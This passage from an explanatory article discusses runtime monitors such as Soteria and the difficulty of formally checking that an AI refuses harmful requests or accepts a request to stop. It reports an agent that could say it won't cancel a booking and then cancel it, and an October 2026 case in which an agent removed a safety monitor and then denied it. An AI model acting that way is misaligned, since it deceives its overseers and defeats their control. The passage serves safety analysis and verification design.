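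With the monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% when it had only the tools and the policy. On 43 tasks with files, documents and command lines, Soteria raised the share that the same model completed without breaking a rule from 11.6% to 18.6%, but lowered the share it completed overall from 30.2% to 18.6%. The model no longer finished some tasks that it had previously finished by breaking a rule.

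### What is missing for a formal check

Checking "the assistant can refuse every harmful request" for a real model requires definitions of "refuse", "request" and "harmful" that a program can apply. "Harmful" is hard to define this way. In the firework question, for example, whether the answer does harm depends on the user's plans, which may not appear in the conversation. Partial answers make "refuse" hard to define too, and Larsen's experiment needed a third label for answers between refusal and compliance.

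"The same request" is also hard to define, because the last message is only part of what the model reads. According to the 2025 Model Spec, a developer may send any sequence of messages, including messages attributed to the assistant that it didn't write. OpenAI may add system messages that the developer can't see, and ChatGPT truncates long conversations, so the model may no longer have the part that made a request harmful. Two runs that look identical to a tester can therefore have different inputs. A formal check would have to fix the whole input or state which parts may vary.

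An agent's text and actions can also disagree. OpenAI's format separates messages to the user from calls to tools, so an agent could write that it won't cancel a booking and then cancel it in the next message. A program that reads only the text would record a refusal. Constantin mentions a related case from October 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

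For agents, defining refusal by tool calls avoids several of these problems. An agent has refused to cancel a booking if the run ends and neither it nor another agent it passed the job to has made a call that cancels the booking. A program can check this from a complete log, and the airline's policy already specifies which cancellations are forbidden. One can then require that, in every state, the software accept a request to stop, whatever the language model writes.

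Rules about later events complicate this last requirement. If an agent has written a file and must still read it back, stopping at once would break the rule. The software could allow a write only while the reading tool is available, and let the agent make that one read call before it stops. The tool might still fail after the write, so the designer also has to decide what counts as a safe stop when the file hasn't been checked.
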